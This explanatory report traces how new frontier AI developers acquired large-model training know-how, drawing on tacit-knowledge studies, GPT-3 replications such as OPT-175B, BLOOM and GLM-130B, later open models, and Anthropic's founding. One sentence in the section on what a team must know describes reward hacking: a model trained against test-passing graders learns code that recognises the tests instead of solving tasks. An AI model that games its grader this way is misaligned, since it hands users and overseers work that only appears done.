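# How quickly new frontier AI developers acquired large-scale training know-how

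## What training know-how is and how it can reach a new developer

Training know-how is what a team needs to know to make a large AI training run succeed, including how to choose data and settings, engineer the computer cluster and diagnose faults. The models discussed here are large language models, which write text and code and have billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. When the American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, very few organisations could train a model of that size. Several newcomers have since tried to match the leaders. Anthropic (a company started by former OpenAI employees), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and Elon Musk's company xAI caught up or came close within one to four years. Other newcomers did not, including some with famous founders and some with very large budgets.

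An entrant is a developer that starts training large models when others already hold the lead. The frontier is the best general-purpose models available at a given date, as measured by a named index or set of benchmarks (fixed collections of test tasks). The leaders had good commercial reasons not to share their know-how. How entrants acquired theirs bears on how long a lead in AI can last, and on how much an AI system would have to learn before it could train a model by itself.

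### What a team has to know

Work on a large model starts with pretraining, which usually takes most of the compute (the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours). The model processes trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model with worked examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A reasoning model has learned by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of steps before it answers.

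Any recent textbook covers that much. The details are harder, starting with data. Raw web text is full of duplicates, menus and spam, so a team filters it. Suppose the filter favours well-written pages and so removes most of the forum threads where programmers fix each other's bugs. The finished model will be worse at code, and the team may find out only after it has spent the budget. Teams usually guard against this with an ablation, a small experiment that changes one ingredient of the recipe. In this case, they would train two small models that differ only in the filter and compare them. But some differences between small models vanish in large ones, so a team has to know which small results to trust.

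The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's parameters. If it is too high, the model's prediction error jumps and may never come back down. If it is too low, the model learns much more slowly than it could, which wastes chip-hours. The best value depends on the model's size and design. Testing ten values at full scale would be too expensive, so teams tune small models and extrapolate. Newer designs add more settings. In a mixture of experts, only part of the parameters (a few "experts") processes each piece of text, which saves compute. But the team must keep the text spread evenly among the experts, or a few get all the training and the rest stay useless.

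Keeping the chips busy is a separate skill. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the run lasts about 18 days if the chips do useful work at 40% of that peak, and about 36 days at 20%. The percentage depends on how engineers divide the model among the chips, how long the chips wait for each other's results, and how fast the run restarts after a breakdown, which happens nearly every day with that many chips.

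The worst problems trigger no alarm. A slightly defective chip, for example, can occasionally return a wrong number without an error message. The run continues and the error curve looks about right, while the bad numbers spread into every copy of the parameters. An engineer who has seen this before will suspect the hardware, run the same batch on two machines and compare the outputs digit by digit. Without that experience, an engineer may spend three weeks looking for a fault in the data. Post-training can also go wrong silently. If the grader rewards code that passes its tests, the model may learn to write code that recognises the tests instead of solving the task.

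### Knowledge that stays out of the papers

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders have not written down or cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell. An engineer can explain in an afternoon what she never wrote down, but if she cannot describe a skill, others have to learn it by working beside her or develop it themselves.

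The classic field study is *The TEA Set*, in which the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the technique for building the TEA laser reached seven British laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this gas laser in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got above about half that. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a group with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

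The papers were not enough, partly because their authors held things back. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" and never enough to let others do it. But a complete and honest document could fail too. Collins gave an example much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* with him. A builder with only the circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long and its inductance too high, so the laser did not work. A builder who had visited another laboratory knew to make a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

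Contact with a working group did not guarantee success either. Attempts to build a laser after a visit often failed and led to more visits and calls, because the source laboratories did not know which details mattered. One of them passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that not knowing that rough shapes would work wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Know-how includes a good deal of knowledge about what one can safely ignore, which authors rarely think to publish.

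Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed. If training is similar, a new developer gains much more from hiring people who have run large training runs than from hiring people who only worked near them. Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved people moving for a long stay; the rest happened through visits and telephone calls. Rival AI companies do not let each other visit their clusters, so they probably have to rely more on hiring than the laser builders did.

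Collins cautioned that the TEA laser suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the skill was visible in physical objects. Written accounts also improved. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American laboratory still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Reinvention was also possible. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. By contrast, Western groups needed twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

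MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) extended the argument to a much larger project, the design of nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* uses the history of the bomb and the recollections of its designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons design. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would be in a qualified sense uninvented, and a later programme would have to reinvent much of what it wanted to copy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. In their popular account in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy.

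A secret American experiment offers partial evidence to the contrary. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore laboratory in California gave three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons only unclassified material and asked them to produce a credible weapon design. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they succeeded. However, they only had to produce a design, while Los Alamos had needed thousands of people for the engineering as well. A good physicist can work out a lot on paper, but training a model looks more like the engineering. One large difference is that a failed training experiment uses chip-hours, and a small one uses few of them, so a team can tolerate far more failures than a bomb programme can.

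### How fast secrets leak in other industries

Industrial economists have measured how long firms keep technical knowledge to themselves, which offers a comparison for AI developers. The economist Edwin Mansfield's 1985 survey of 100 American firms found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and learned the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year.

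A firm that has information about a new product still needs time and money to imitate it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, also describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators needed about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its cost, but for about half the products, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work. Mansfield traces many of these cases to know-how that the innovator had built up on related products and had not disclosed in its patents.

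These figures suggest that a rival would need a little under two and a half years to match a product that took two years to develop, with one year for the information to leak and 70% of two years for the imitation. This is a rough estimate, since imitators can start before they know everything. An AI entrant that matches a leading model within a year is quick by that standard.

Mansfield's figures are not broken down by the route the knowledge took. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 respondents, who answered for 130 lines of business, to rate ways of learning about a rival's new technology from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The last column below adds the nearest counterpart among AI developers.

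| Way of learning | New processes | New products | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 | An entrant's own trial and error |
| Licensing | 4.58 | 4.62 | Paid access to another developer's technology |
| Reverse engineering | 4.07 | 4.83 | Probing or copying a model through its outputs |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 | Papers, technical reports, released models |
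| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.02 | 4.08 | Hiring from leading laboratories |
| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 | Little used |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 | Talk among engineers |

On average, firms thought they learned most from their own research, and they rated publications and hiring about equally. This suggests that people are not always the main carrier of know-how. But ratings varied widely between industries. In one group of 43 lines of business, hiring scored 5.1 for new processes, higher than any other method. The sample also left out firms without publicly traded securities, and therefore most start-ups, a group that includes many AI entrants. Conversation may matter more than its low score suggests. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, found engineers at competing firms who routinely traded proprietary know-how with colleagues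 they had met at conferences and elsewhere.

### Three channels and their predictions

Know-how can reach a new developer through three main channels: the people it hires, published work, and its own trial and error. Published work includes papers, code, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

If people carry the know-how, teams of veterans should start fast while those without veterans stall, even when both have read the same papers and own similar clusters. An established company that falls behind should be able to recover by hiring. The laser study suggests a narrower version, in which the hires who matter are those who have trained large models themselves. A laboratory that reached the frontier with almost no staff from the leading developers would be strong evidence against this account.

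If new developers learn training know-how from papers, how quickly they acquire it should depend on when those papers are published. Entrants should catch up at about the same time, in the months after a detailed recipe or a strong open-weight model comes out, whoever is on their staff. They should fall behind again on methods that the leaders have stopped describing.

Entrants that depend on trial and error, by contrast, should need repeated runs and large budgets for experiments. Their failures should be visible in abandoned models, weak first releases, and steady improvement from one generation to the next. Prior experience elsewhere should matter less for them than time and compute.

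Levin and colleagues found that industries that learn a lot from publications also tend to learn a lot from conversation and hiring, so an entrant strong in one of these channels is likely to be strong in the others. They also cite the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use technology that others developed, which it builds by doing its own research. A team that has never had a training run fail will not learn much from a paper on how to prevent failures. An experienced hire may be valuable mainly because she knows which experiments to skip, so her new employer benefits from trial and error that others have already done.

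### Two explanations that can pass for know-how

A new developer can also catch up without learning much. Outsiders see a benchmark score and a release date, but they can't tell from these how well the team understands what it did.

One rival explanation for a fast start is compute. An entrant whose recipe needs twice as much calculation for the same result can hide that weakness by using a cluster twice the size. More compute also lets an entrant run more ablations, and so learn by trial and error in months what might otherwise take years. This second effect is real learning, which makes compute hard to separate from know-how. Famous researchers add to the difficulty because they attract investors, whose money buys chips. A fast start by a well-known team could therefore reflect either compute or know-how until somebody compares it with teams that had the same compute but different people,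 or the same kind of people but less compute.

The other is distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. An entrant sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up much of the behaviour, but the team learns little about how the original developer produced it. This is close to reverse engineering, which respondents to Levin and colleagues' survey found much more useful for products than for processes. Any customer can query the product, a model on sale, but cannot see the process used to train it. Leading laboratories have publicly accused several entrants of distillation.

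Distillation has limits that help distinguish it from know-how. It needs an existing teacher model, so it can bring an entrant close to the frontier much more easily than past it. It also works on top of pretraining, so an entrant that efficiently pretrains a strong model on its own cluster has shown some skill, whatever it did afterwards.

### Three clocks

A new developer's speed can be measured in three ways. The time from founding to first competitive model ends when the entrant releases a model it trained itself that matches, on a named index or set of benchmarks, a model that one of the leaders still offers as current. The time from founding to frontier ends when one of the entrant's models equals or beats the best model available. The lag is the number of months between a leading model's release and the release of the entrant's first model of equal measured capability.

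Suppose a company starts in January 2023, releases its first competitive model in July 2024 and reaches the frontier in January 2026. The first two clocks, which both start at founding, stop at 18 and 36 months. If the July 2024 model equalled one that a leader had released in November 2023, the company's lag at that point was eight months. The lag can grow again later, but the founding clocks don't measure this because each stops permanently when the company reaches its milestone.

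A laboratory inside an old company has no founding date, so the count has to start from its first serious effort to train large models. Developers also release models weeks or months after they finish training them, and differences in that delay can lengthen or shorten the lag. The choice of benchmark affects the lag most, because an entrant that trains heavily on material resembling the tests can close the measured gap while users still find its model clearly worse.

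## Teams that worked from public papers: GPT-3 copies and later open models

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published on 28 May 2020, gave the model's dimensions, learning rate and data sources, but OpenAI released neither the parameters nor the training code. Many of the teams that then tried to build a similar model had few or no members who had trained one at a leading laboratory. They worked from papers and code that others had released, using their own clusters. Their results are the best available evidence on how much know-how a team can gain from reading.

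### Crashes in a very small model

In 2021 a team at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tried to train two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The larger had 355 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion. The team took its settings from papers and public code, but its runs still crashed. It described the work in *Mistral* (2021), a project unrelated to the company Mistral AI.

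Teams do most of the arithmetic in a large run with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. The Stanford team's format cannot hold a value above about 65,000. The team saw in its logs that values inside the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, were growing past this limit. The same model trained properly with 32-bit numbers. Other groups that the researchers asked for help mostly suggested different settings. The researchers tried changing the learning rate, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) settings and the amount of weight decay, which keeps parameters small, but none of these changes worked.

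The Stanford team found the answer in other groups' code. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, had released code for its GPT-Neo model. That code used a library whose attention function switched to 32-bit numbers by default for the one multiplication that was overflowing. Megatron-LM, the chip maker NVIDIA's open training code, did the same and also divided one input by the layer number, which kept the result small. The team copied both fixes, and its models then trained reliably.

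The fix was already public, but only someone who knew what to look for could have found it. The GPT-3 paper did not state which number format OpenAI had used. The missing detail was trivial to explain once someone had found it, like the capacitor frame in Collins's laser story. Unlike the laser builders, the Stanford team got it without visiting anyone, because working code contains many details that its developers never thought to write up.

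### The copies of GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished for Rethink Priorities at the end of 2022, is the most detailed study of the larger copies. Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model GPT-3-like if it predicted text token by token, used all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. He counted a model as a replication only if it had GPT-3's architecture and scored within 2% of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks.

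The table counts months from the date of the GPT-3 paper. The last column mostly follows Cottier's judgements.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Months after GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 200 billion | April 2021 | 11 | Probably weaker |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 | 12 | Unclear (mostly Korean) |
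| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | 14 | Broadly similar |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | 280 billion | December 2021 | 18 (trained after 7) | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta, US | 175 billion | May 2022 | 23 | Slightly weaker |
| BLOOM | BigScience, international | 176 billion | July 2022 | 25 | Broadly similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu, China | 130 billion | August 2022 | 26 | Probably better |

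Gopher was the fastest, but it is poor evidence about learning from papers because DeepMind was already a leading laboratory with its own experts and chips. It had also hired Geoffrey Irving from OpenAI in October 2019, and he told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived. Cottier thinks that in 2020 DeepMind and Google had everything they needed except the insight that very large language models would be so useful, which the GPT-3 paper gave them.

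Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) took PanGu-α's general design and its method of scoring web pages for quality from GPT-3, but they had to work out much of the rest. They used Huawei's software to divide the model among 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips, combining five techniques. No existing collection of Chinese text was big enough, so they built their own by cutting nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes. The usual program for finding near-duplicate documents took over eight hours on less than 200 megabytes, so they wrote a faster one.

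All this produced a model larger than GPT-3 in eleven months, but it was trained less thoroughly. The 200-billion-parameter version was trained on about 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Parameter counts, which are easy to copy from a paper, were a poor measure of how close the copies had come to GPT-3.

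### Inside Meta's OPT-175B run

Meta's copy of GPT-3 gives the clearest view of what a team had to learn during the training run. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all of Meta's notes on the model's development, including the engineers' full 114-page logbook.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, largely followed GPT-3's published settings, partly to lower the risk of instability, but they doubled the peak learning rate and used smaller batches. They also left out some parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because their own tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters showed that those parts tended to destabilise training.

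The run started on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022, on 992 NVIDIA A100 chips. When it was going well, each chip did 147 trillion operations per second, 47% of its theoretical peak. But the cluster spent only 52% to 59% of its time on useful training, according to Glenn Lockwood's page on the run, *OPT-175B*.

Broken hardware caused much of the lost time. Engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Each time, they paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, took them out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Zhang and colleagues infer that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times, because engineers replaced more than 100 machines.

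The model's prediction error, or loss, also repeatedly shot up and did not come back down. The engineers learned to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate. They found two warning signs that helped them choose the checkpoint. The first was that the loss scale tended to collapse towards zero before a divergence. The loss scale is a multiplier that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, and the software reduces it whenever a calculation overflows. The second was a jump in the size of the values in the model's last layer. The team therefore restarted from points where the loss scale was still healthy and where those values afterwards fell.

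Other experiments in the middle of the run had mixed results:

- Early on, the team tightened the limit on how large a single update could be, from 1.0 to 0.3, and training became more stable.
- It switched to a simpler optimiser, saw progress stall, and switched back.
- Resetting the loss scale rescued the run after some divergences but not others.
- A newer version of Megatron-LM made the run faster and eased the growth of the internal values.

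The GPT-3 paper gave Meta a starting point but didn't explain how to handle these problems. Meta may have caused some of them itself by doubling the published learning rate, which it then had to keep lowering. The published rate may have been low to avoid such trouble. Small experiments only partly made up for Meta's lack of experience. The abstract for a talk on the project at @Scale, an engineering conference, lists the limits of transferring small-scale results among its topics.

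OPT-175B's average score across 14 language tasks roughly matched GPT-3's when the prompt contained no worked examples, and fell somewhat behind when it did. Cottier put the average shortfall at about 2%, just within his threshold for a replication. But people who used both models complained that OPT-175B was much worse in practice, and Cottier later wrote that he would probably not have counted it as a success if he had started the study again. The complaints are hard to interpret because OpenAI had improved GPT-3 since 2020, and users were comparing OPT-175B with the newer version.

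Those 23 months are also a poor measure of how long the learning took. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* reports that the project took 78 days from its start to the finished model, and that Meta published four months later. Meta therefore waited about sixteen months before it began. By then it had already trained ordinary models of up to 13 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 1.1 trillion. With that background, Meta acquired the remaining know-how in less than three months, though its copy of GPT-3 was imperfect.

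### Different cures for the same fault

The teams training BLOOM and GLM-130B had similar problems at about the same time. BigScience, an open workshop coordinated by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the run used 384 A100 chips for about three and a half months, with four spare eight-chip machines in case of failures.

BigScience's 2021 practice model, with just over 100 billion parameters, had been unstable. To be safe, the team gave BLOOM an extra step that rescales the output of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The team knew from its own tests that this step made the model somewhat worse at tasks when the prompt included no examples. It later acknowledged that the step might have been unnecessary, because the practice runs had used the same 16-bit number format that troubled Stanford,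 while BLOOM used another with a much wider range. BigScience may have given up some of its model's quality for a precaution it did not need, much as Collins's laser builders lost months to unnecessary precautions.

The Tsinghua team read about this fix and rejected it because of the penalty. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that loss spikes became more frequent as training went on. The team traced them to the embedding layer, where the gradients (which the optimiser uses to change the parameters) were often several orders of magnitude larger than in other layers early in training. It scaled those gradients down. The final run then had only three late divergences, which the team resolved by shrinking the gradients further. Hardware failures still interrupted the run many times.

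Meta lowered the learning rate, BigScience added a layer and Tsinghua shrank a gradient, all in response to what looked like the same symptom, spikes in the training loss. None of them had a reliable published diagnosis to work from. But the Tsinghua team could compare its spikes with those of OPT-175B and BLOOM, and it knew the drawback of one remedy before trying it. Later teams could read all three accounts.

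### What held the copies back

Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model and scarce expertise as the second. He estimated that the average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, though he cautioned that salaries understate how hard it is to find the right people. Falling prices helped later entrants. He estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's model, a difference he attributed mostly to Meta's newer chips. Including experiments and failed attempts, his totals were $49 million and $6 million.

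He also estimated how far money could replace experience. An entrant with about $2 million for compute would have needed the staff and hardware of the best three to seven laboratories, because the budget left almost no room for mistakes. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

Published technical details helped imitators less than one might expect. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing every setting saves an imitator about 8% of its total compute (range 1% to 20%). Copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI perhaps a month on GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3. The lack of good open code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks, so the stronger team depended less on what others had released. Cottier thought the publicity around GPT-3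 sped up the copies more than any technical detail did. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months to discover what GPT-3 had demonstrated.

These are one researcher's estimates. Many are uncertain by a factor of ten, and he says they rest partly on intuition, but the dates in the table support his main point. If papers had been the limiting factor, the copies should have appeared close together. Huawei, Naver and AI21 did announce theirs within four months of one another, but BigScience and Tsinghua had the same papers and needed another year. Neither could begin its main run until someone else provided the chips. French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million for computing, and the start-up Zhipu paid for Tsinghua's.

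EleutherAI also learned from more than published papers. Stella Biderman, a main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the team talked a lot with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The team had also already trained several smaller models, and she thought it "probably got a bit lucky". Such conversations don't appear in a paper's references, and other open teams may have relied on them too.

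### A thicker public record

Later entrants had much more published work to learn from. In February 2023, Meta's first LLaMA paper described a model with 65 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from public sources in about three weeks on 2,048 A100 chips. A version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size, and nearly everyone who copied it had made the same mistake. DeepMind pointed this out in its Chinchilla paper in March 2022, too late for Meta's first copy of GPT-3.

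The Llama 2 paper, published in July 2023, added a long account of post-training with human preferences. The Llama 3 report of July 2024 described a run on about 16,000 H100 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them without an engineer. Two and a half years earlier, Meta's staff had restarted the OPT-175B run by hand dozens of times. Meta also released the Llama parameters, so other teams could compare their own models with a known good one at every stage.

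Smaller organisations also began to publish their problems. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* explains how a small team set up its own cluster for a 70-billion-parameter model, and includes the scripts it used. Marin, an open project from Stanford, posts its experiments while they are still running, including the failed ones. One entry in its *Selected Experiment Reports* describes how the model's raw output scores exploded in the last phase of training, as the learning rate fell towards zero, and how a small penalty on large scores, known as z-loss, reduced the problem. Newcomers can now find this fix in a list with a link to the data, whereas in 2021 the Stanford team had to find a comparable one in a library it was not using.

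Some of the people who had this know-how published it to teach others. Stas Bekman, the lead engineer on BLOOM, later wrote an open handbook for people who train models. Its reading list, ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), collects the public logbooks and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about instabilities and settings. By August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory was teaching the subject to people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. Its lecture, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), draws on the laboratory's own runs to explain checkpointing, automatic restarts and how to handle failures.

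### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Four recent models show what a team could build with this richer record. SmolLM3 is a small model from Hugging Face. Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. OLMo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, and Trinity Large comes from Arcee AI, an American start-up. Ai2 priced its chips at $2 an hour, and the table uses the same price for SmolLM3 and Apertus. The last column lists an earlier open-weight model that performed roughly as well in the developers' own comparisons.

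| Model and release | Team | Chips | Time | Approximate cost | Earlier model of similar standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters, July 2025 | About a dozen people | 384 H100 | About a month | $0.9 million, with experiments | Other small models |
| Apertus, 70 billion, September 2025 | Over 100 contributors | Up to 4,096 GH200 | About three months | $12 million | Llama 3.1 70B, 14 months earlier |
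| OLMo 3, 32 billion, November 2025 | Dozens of people | Up to 1,024 H100 | 56 days | $2.75 million | Qwen3 32B, 7 months earlier |
| Trinity Large, 400 billion (13 billion active), January 2026 | About 30 staff | 2,048 B300 | 33 days of pretraining | $20 million for four models, with salaries | Llama 4 Maverick, 9 months earlier |

The costs are not strictly comparable, since Arcee's figure includes people and data while Ai2's covers only the chips for the final model. The entrants were also further behind the frontier than the 7 to 14 months in the last column, because Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Maverick all trailed the best commercial models when they were released. Apertus matched Llama on general language tests but was weaker in mathematics and code.

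Even with the better record, a team could have to discard a trillion tokens of training because of a mistake in one line of code. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* of October 2025 describes one case. The SmolLM3 run was about 1 trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion, and the loss curve looked normal. But the model was scoring worse on benchmarks than the team's previous model had at the same stage, even though the previous model was little more than half the size.

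The team had already tested its data and design in small experiments, so it looked for something those experiments had not included. The earlier model had fitted on a single chip, but SmolLM3 was big enough that the engineers had split each layer between two, a technique called tensor parallelism. Their code gave both chips the same seed for generating random starting values, so the two halves of a layer began as copies of each other when they should have been independent. This meant the model learned less than its size allowed. The engineers confirmed the problem by training a smaller model with and without the split, then corrected the seed and restarted training from the beginning.

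The restart and the search for the fault took about 46,000 chip-hours. Together with the planned experiments, they brought the team's use outside the main run to about 161,000 chip-hours, compared with 276,000 for the main run. The team had already trained two generations of models, worked at the company that had coordinated BLOOM, and knew the literature well. But the loss curve looked normal, and without the previous model for comparison, even this team would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

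Ai2 also learned from its own earlier models. OLMo 3 was its third generation in under two years, and Ai2 had devoted much of the work on the second to fixing the loss spikes in the first. As a shortcut in post-training, Ai2 openly used distillation, training on reasoning examples generated by Chinese open-weight models.

Arcee was the least experienced of the four at this scale. It first trained a model from scratch in 2025, and within about six months it went from small models to a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts. By then, DeepSeek's papers had described how to keep the experts in such a model balanced. Arcee also bought much of what it lacked from other companies. Prime Intellect, another start-up, provided the cluster, and DatologyAI, a specialist company, prepared the data. Imbue had likewise thanked NVIDIA, Dell and the cloud company Voltage Park for help with its cluster,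 and wrote that it could not have set it up without Voltage Park's staff. A new developer that hires no veterans of OpenAI or Google can still rent a cluster by the month and get help from the experienced people who maintain it.

By 2026, a few dozen people with $20 million could train a working large model, which almost no one could do in 2020. But they had not come any closer to the best models. In 2023, OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, and the other leading American laboratories became similarly secretive. The open teams could learn only from what Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and one another published, and the models they matched came from those same developers.

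## Anthropic: a team that moved together from OpenAI

The open teams learned mostly from other people's papers and code, and Anthropic's founders had written some of those papers. Seven people left OpenAI together and started the company around the beginning of 2021, though the podcast 80,000 Hours dates the founding to December 2020. They included Dario Amodei, who had run research at OpenAI, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, had led OpenAI's first paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Entrepreneur describes another founder, Jack Clark, as a policy director who had spent over four years at OpenAI. If know-how moves with the people who have it, this group should have made fast progress at the start.

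### From founding to the frontier

The table counts months from January 2021.

| Date | Milestone | Months since founding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Paper describing models of up to 52 billion parameters | 11 |
| Summer 2022 | Working version of Claude, not released to the public | About 18 |
| March 2023 | Public release of Claude | 26 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 38 |

Anthropic released Claude and OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day in March 2023, and GPT-4 was the better model. But that May, Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, ranked Claude above GPT-3.5, which OpenAI was still selling. By that measure, Anthropic had its first competitive model after 26 months. It reached the frontier after 38 months, when Claude 3 Opus narrowly overtook OpenAI's best model, GPT-4 Turbo, on the same site. In 2026, Anthropic's models are still at or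 near the top of general rankings.

Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI depends on which OpenAI model is used for comparison. Claude came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus came out just under twelve months after GPT-4, but only four months after GPT-4 Turbo.

The first clock probably makes Anthropic look slower than it was. In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Brown recalls an early Claude that ran as a bot in the chat program Slack. He dates it once to about nine months before ChatGPT and once to summer 2022. The company held it back because it did not know whether launching it would be good for the world. If it had released that version, the clock might have stopped at around 18 months, but it is hard to say how good the bot was without public test results from the time.

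Anthropic waited only partly by choice. Brown also says that it could not have served the public in 2022 because it had no infrastructure for handling large numbers of users. It had put off building this while it was undecided, and he thinks it hesitated too long. The founders knew how to train models, but Dario Amodei told the journalist Jeremy Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that at the start they had no idea how they would make money.

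### What the founders brought with them

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described Anthropic's first large models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Eight of the paper's 22 authors had also co-written the GPT-3 paper. Five had co-written OpenAI's January 2020 scaling-law paper, which had ten authors. Another of the 22 was Danny Hernandez, who, according to Clearer Thinking, had helped measure how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing.

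The scaling-law paper showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. In its formula, the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11% if the model's size and data grow in the right proportions. A team can train a series of small models, plot their errors on logarithmic scales, and extend the straight line to predict the error of a larger model before training it. Brown says in the InfoCaptor transcript that seeing a straight line like this over twelve orders of magnitude persuaded him to move all his work into scaling.

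The scaling law was public in 2020, but using it was harder than reading it. Nick Joseph, who left OpenAI with the founders and now runs pretraining at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that people often make mistakes when they first try to scale up a model. More compute then stops producing a better model, which looks like a failure of the scaling law. He said it is always hard to know whether you have made a mistake or reached a fundamental limit.

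Someone who has seen the scaling trend hold up to GPT-3 has good reason to look for a mistake when a new run departs from it. A newcomer might reasonably conclude that scaling has stopped working, and give up. The Stanford team's numerical overflows were easier to recognize as errors because they crashed the runs.

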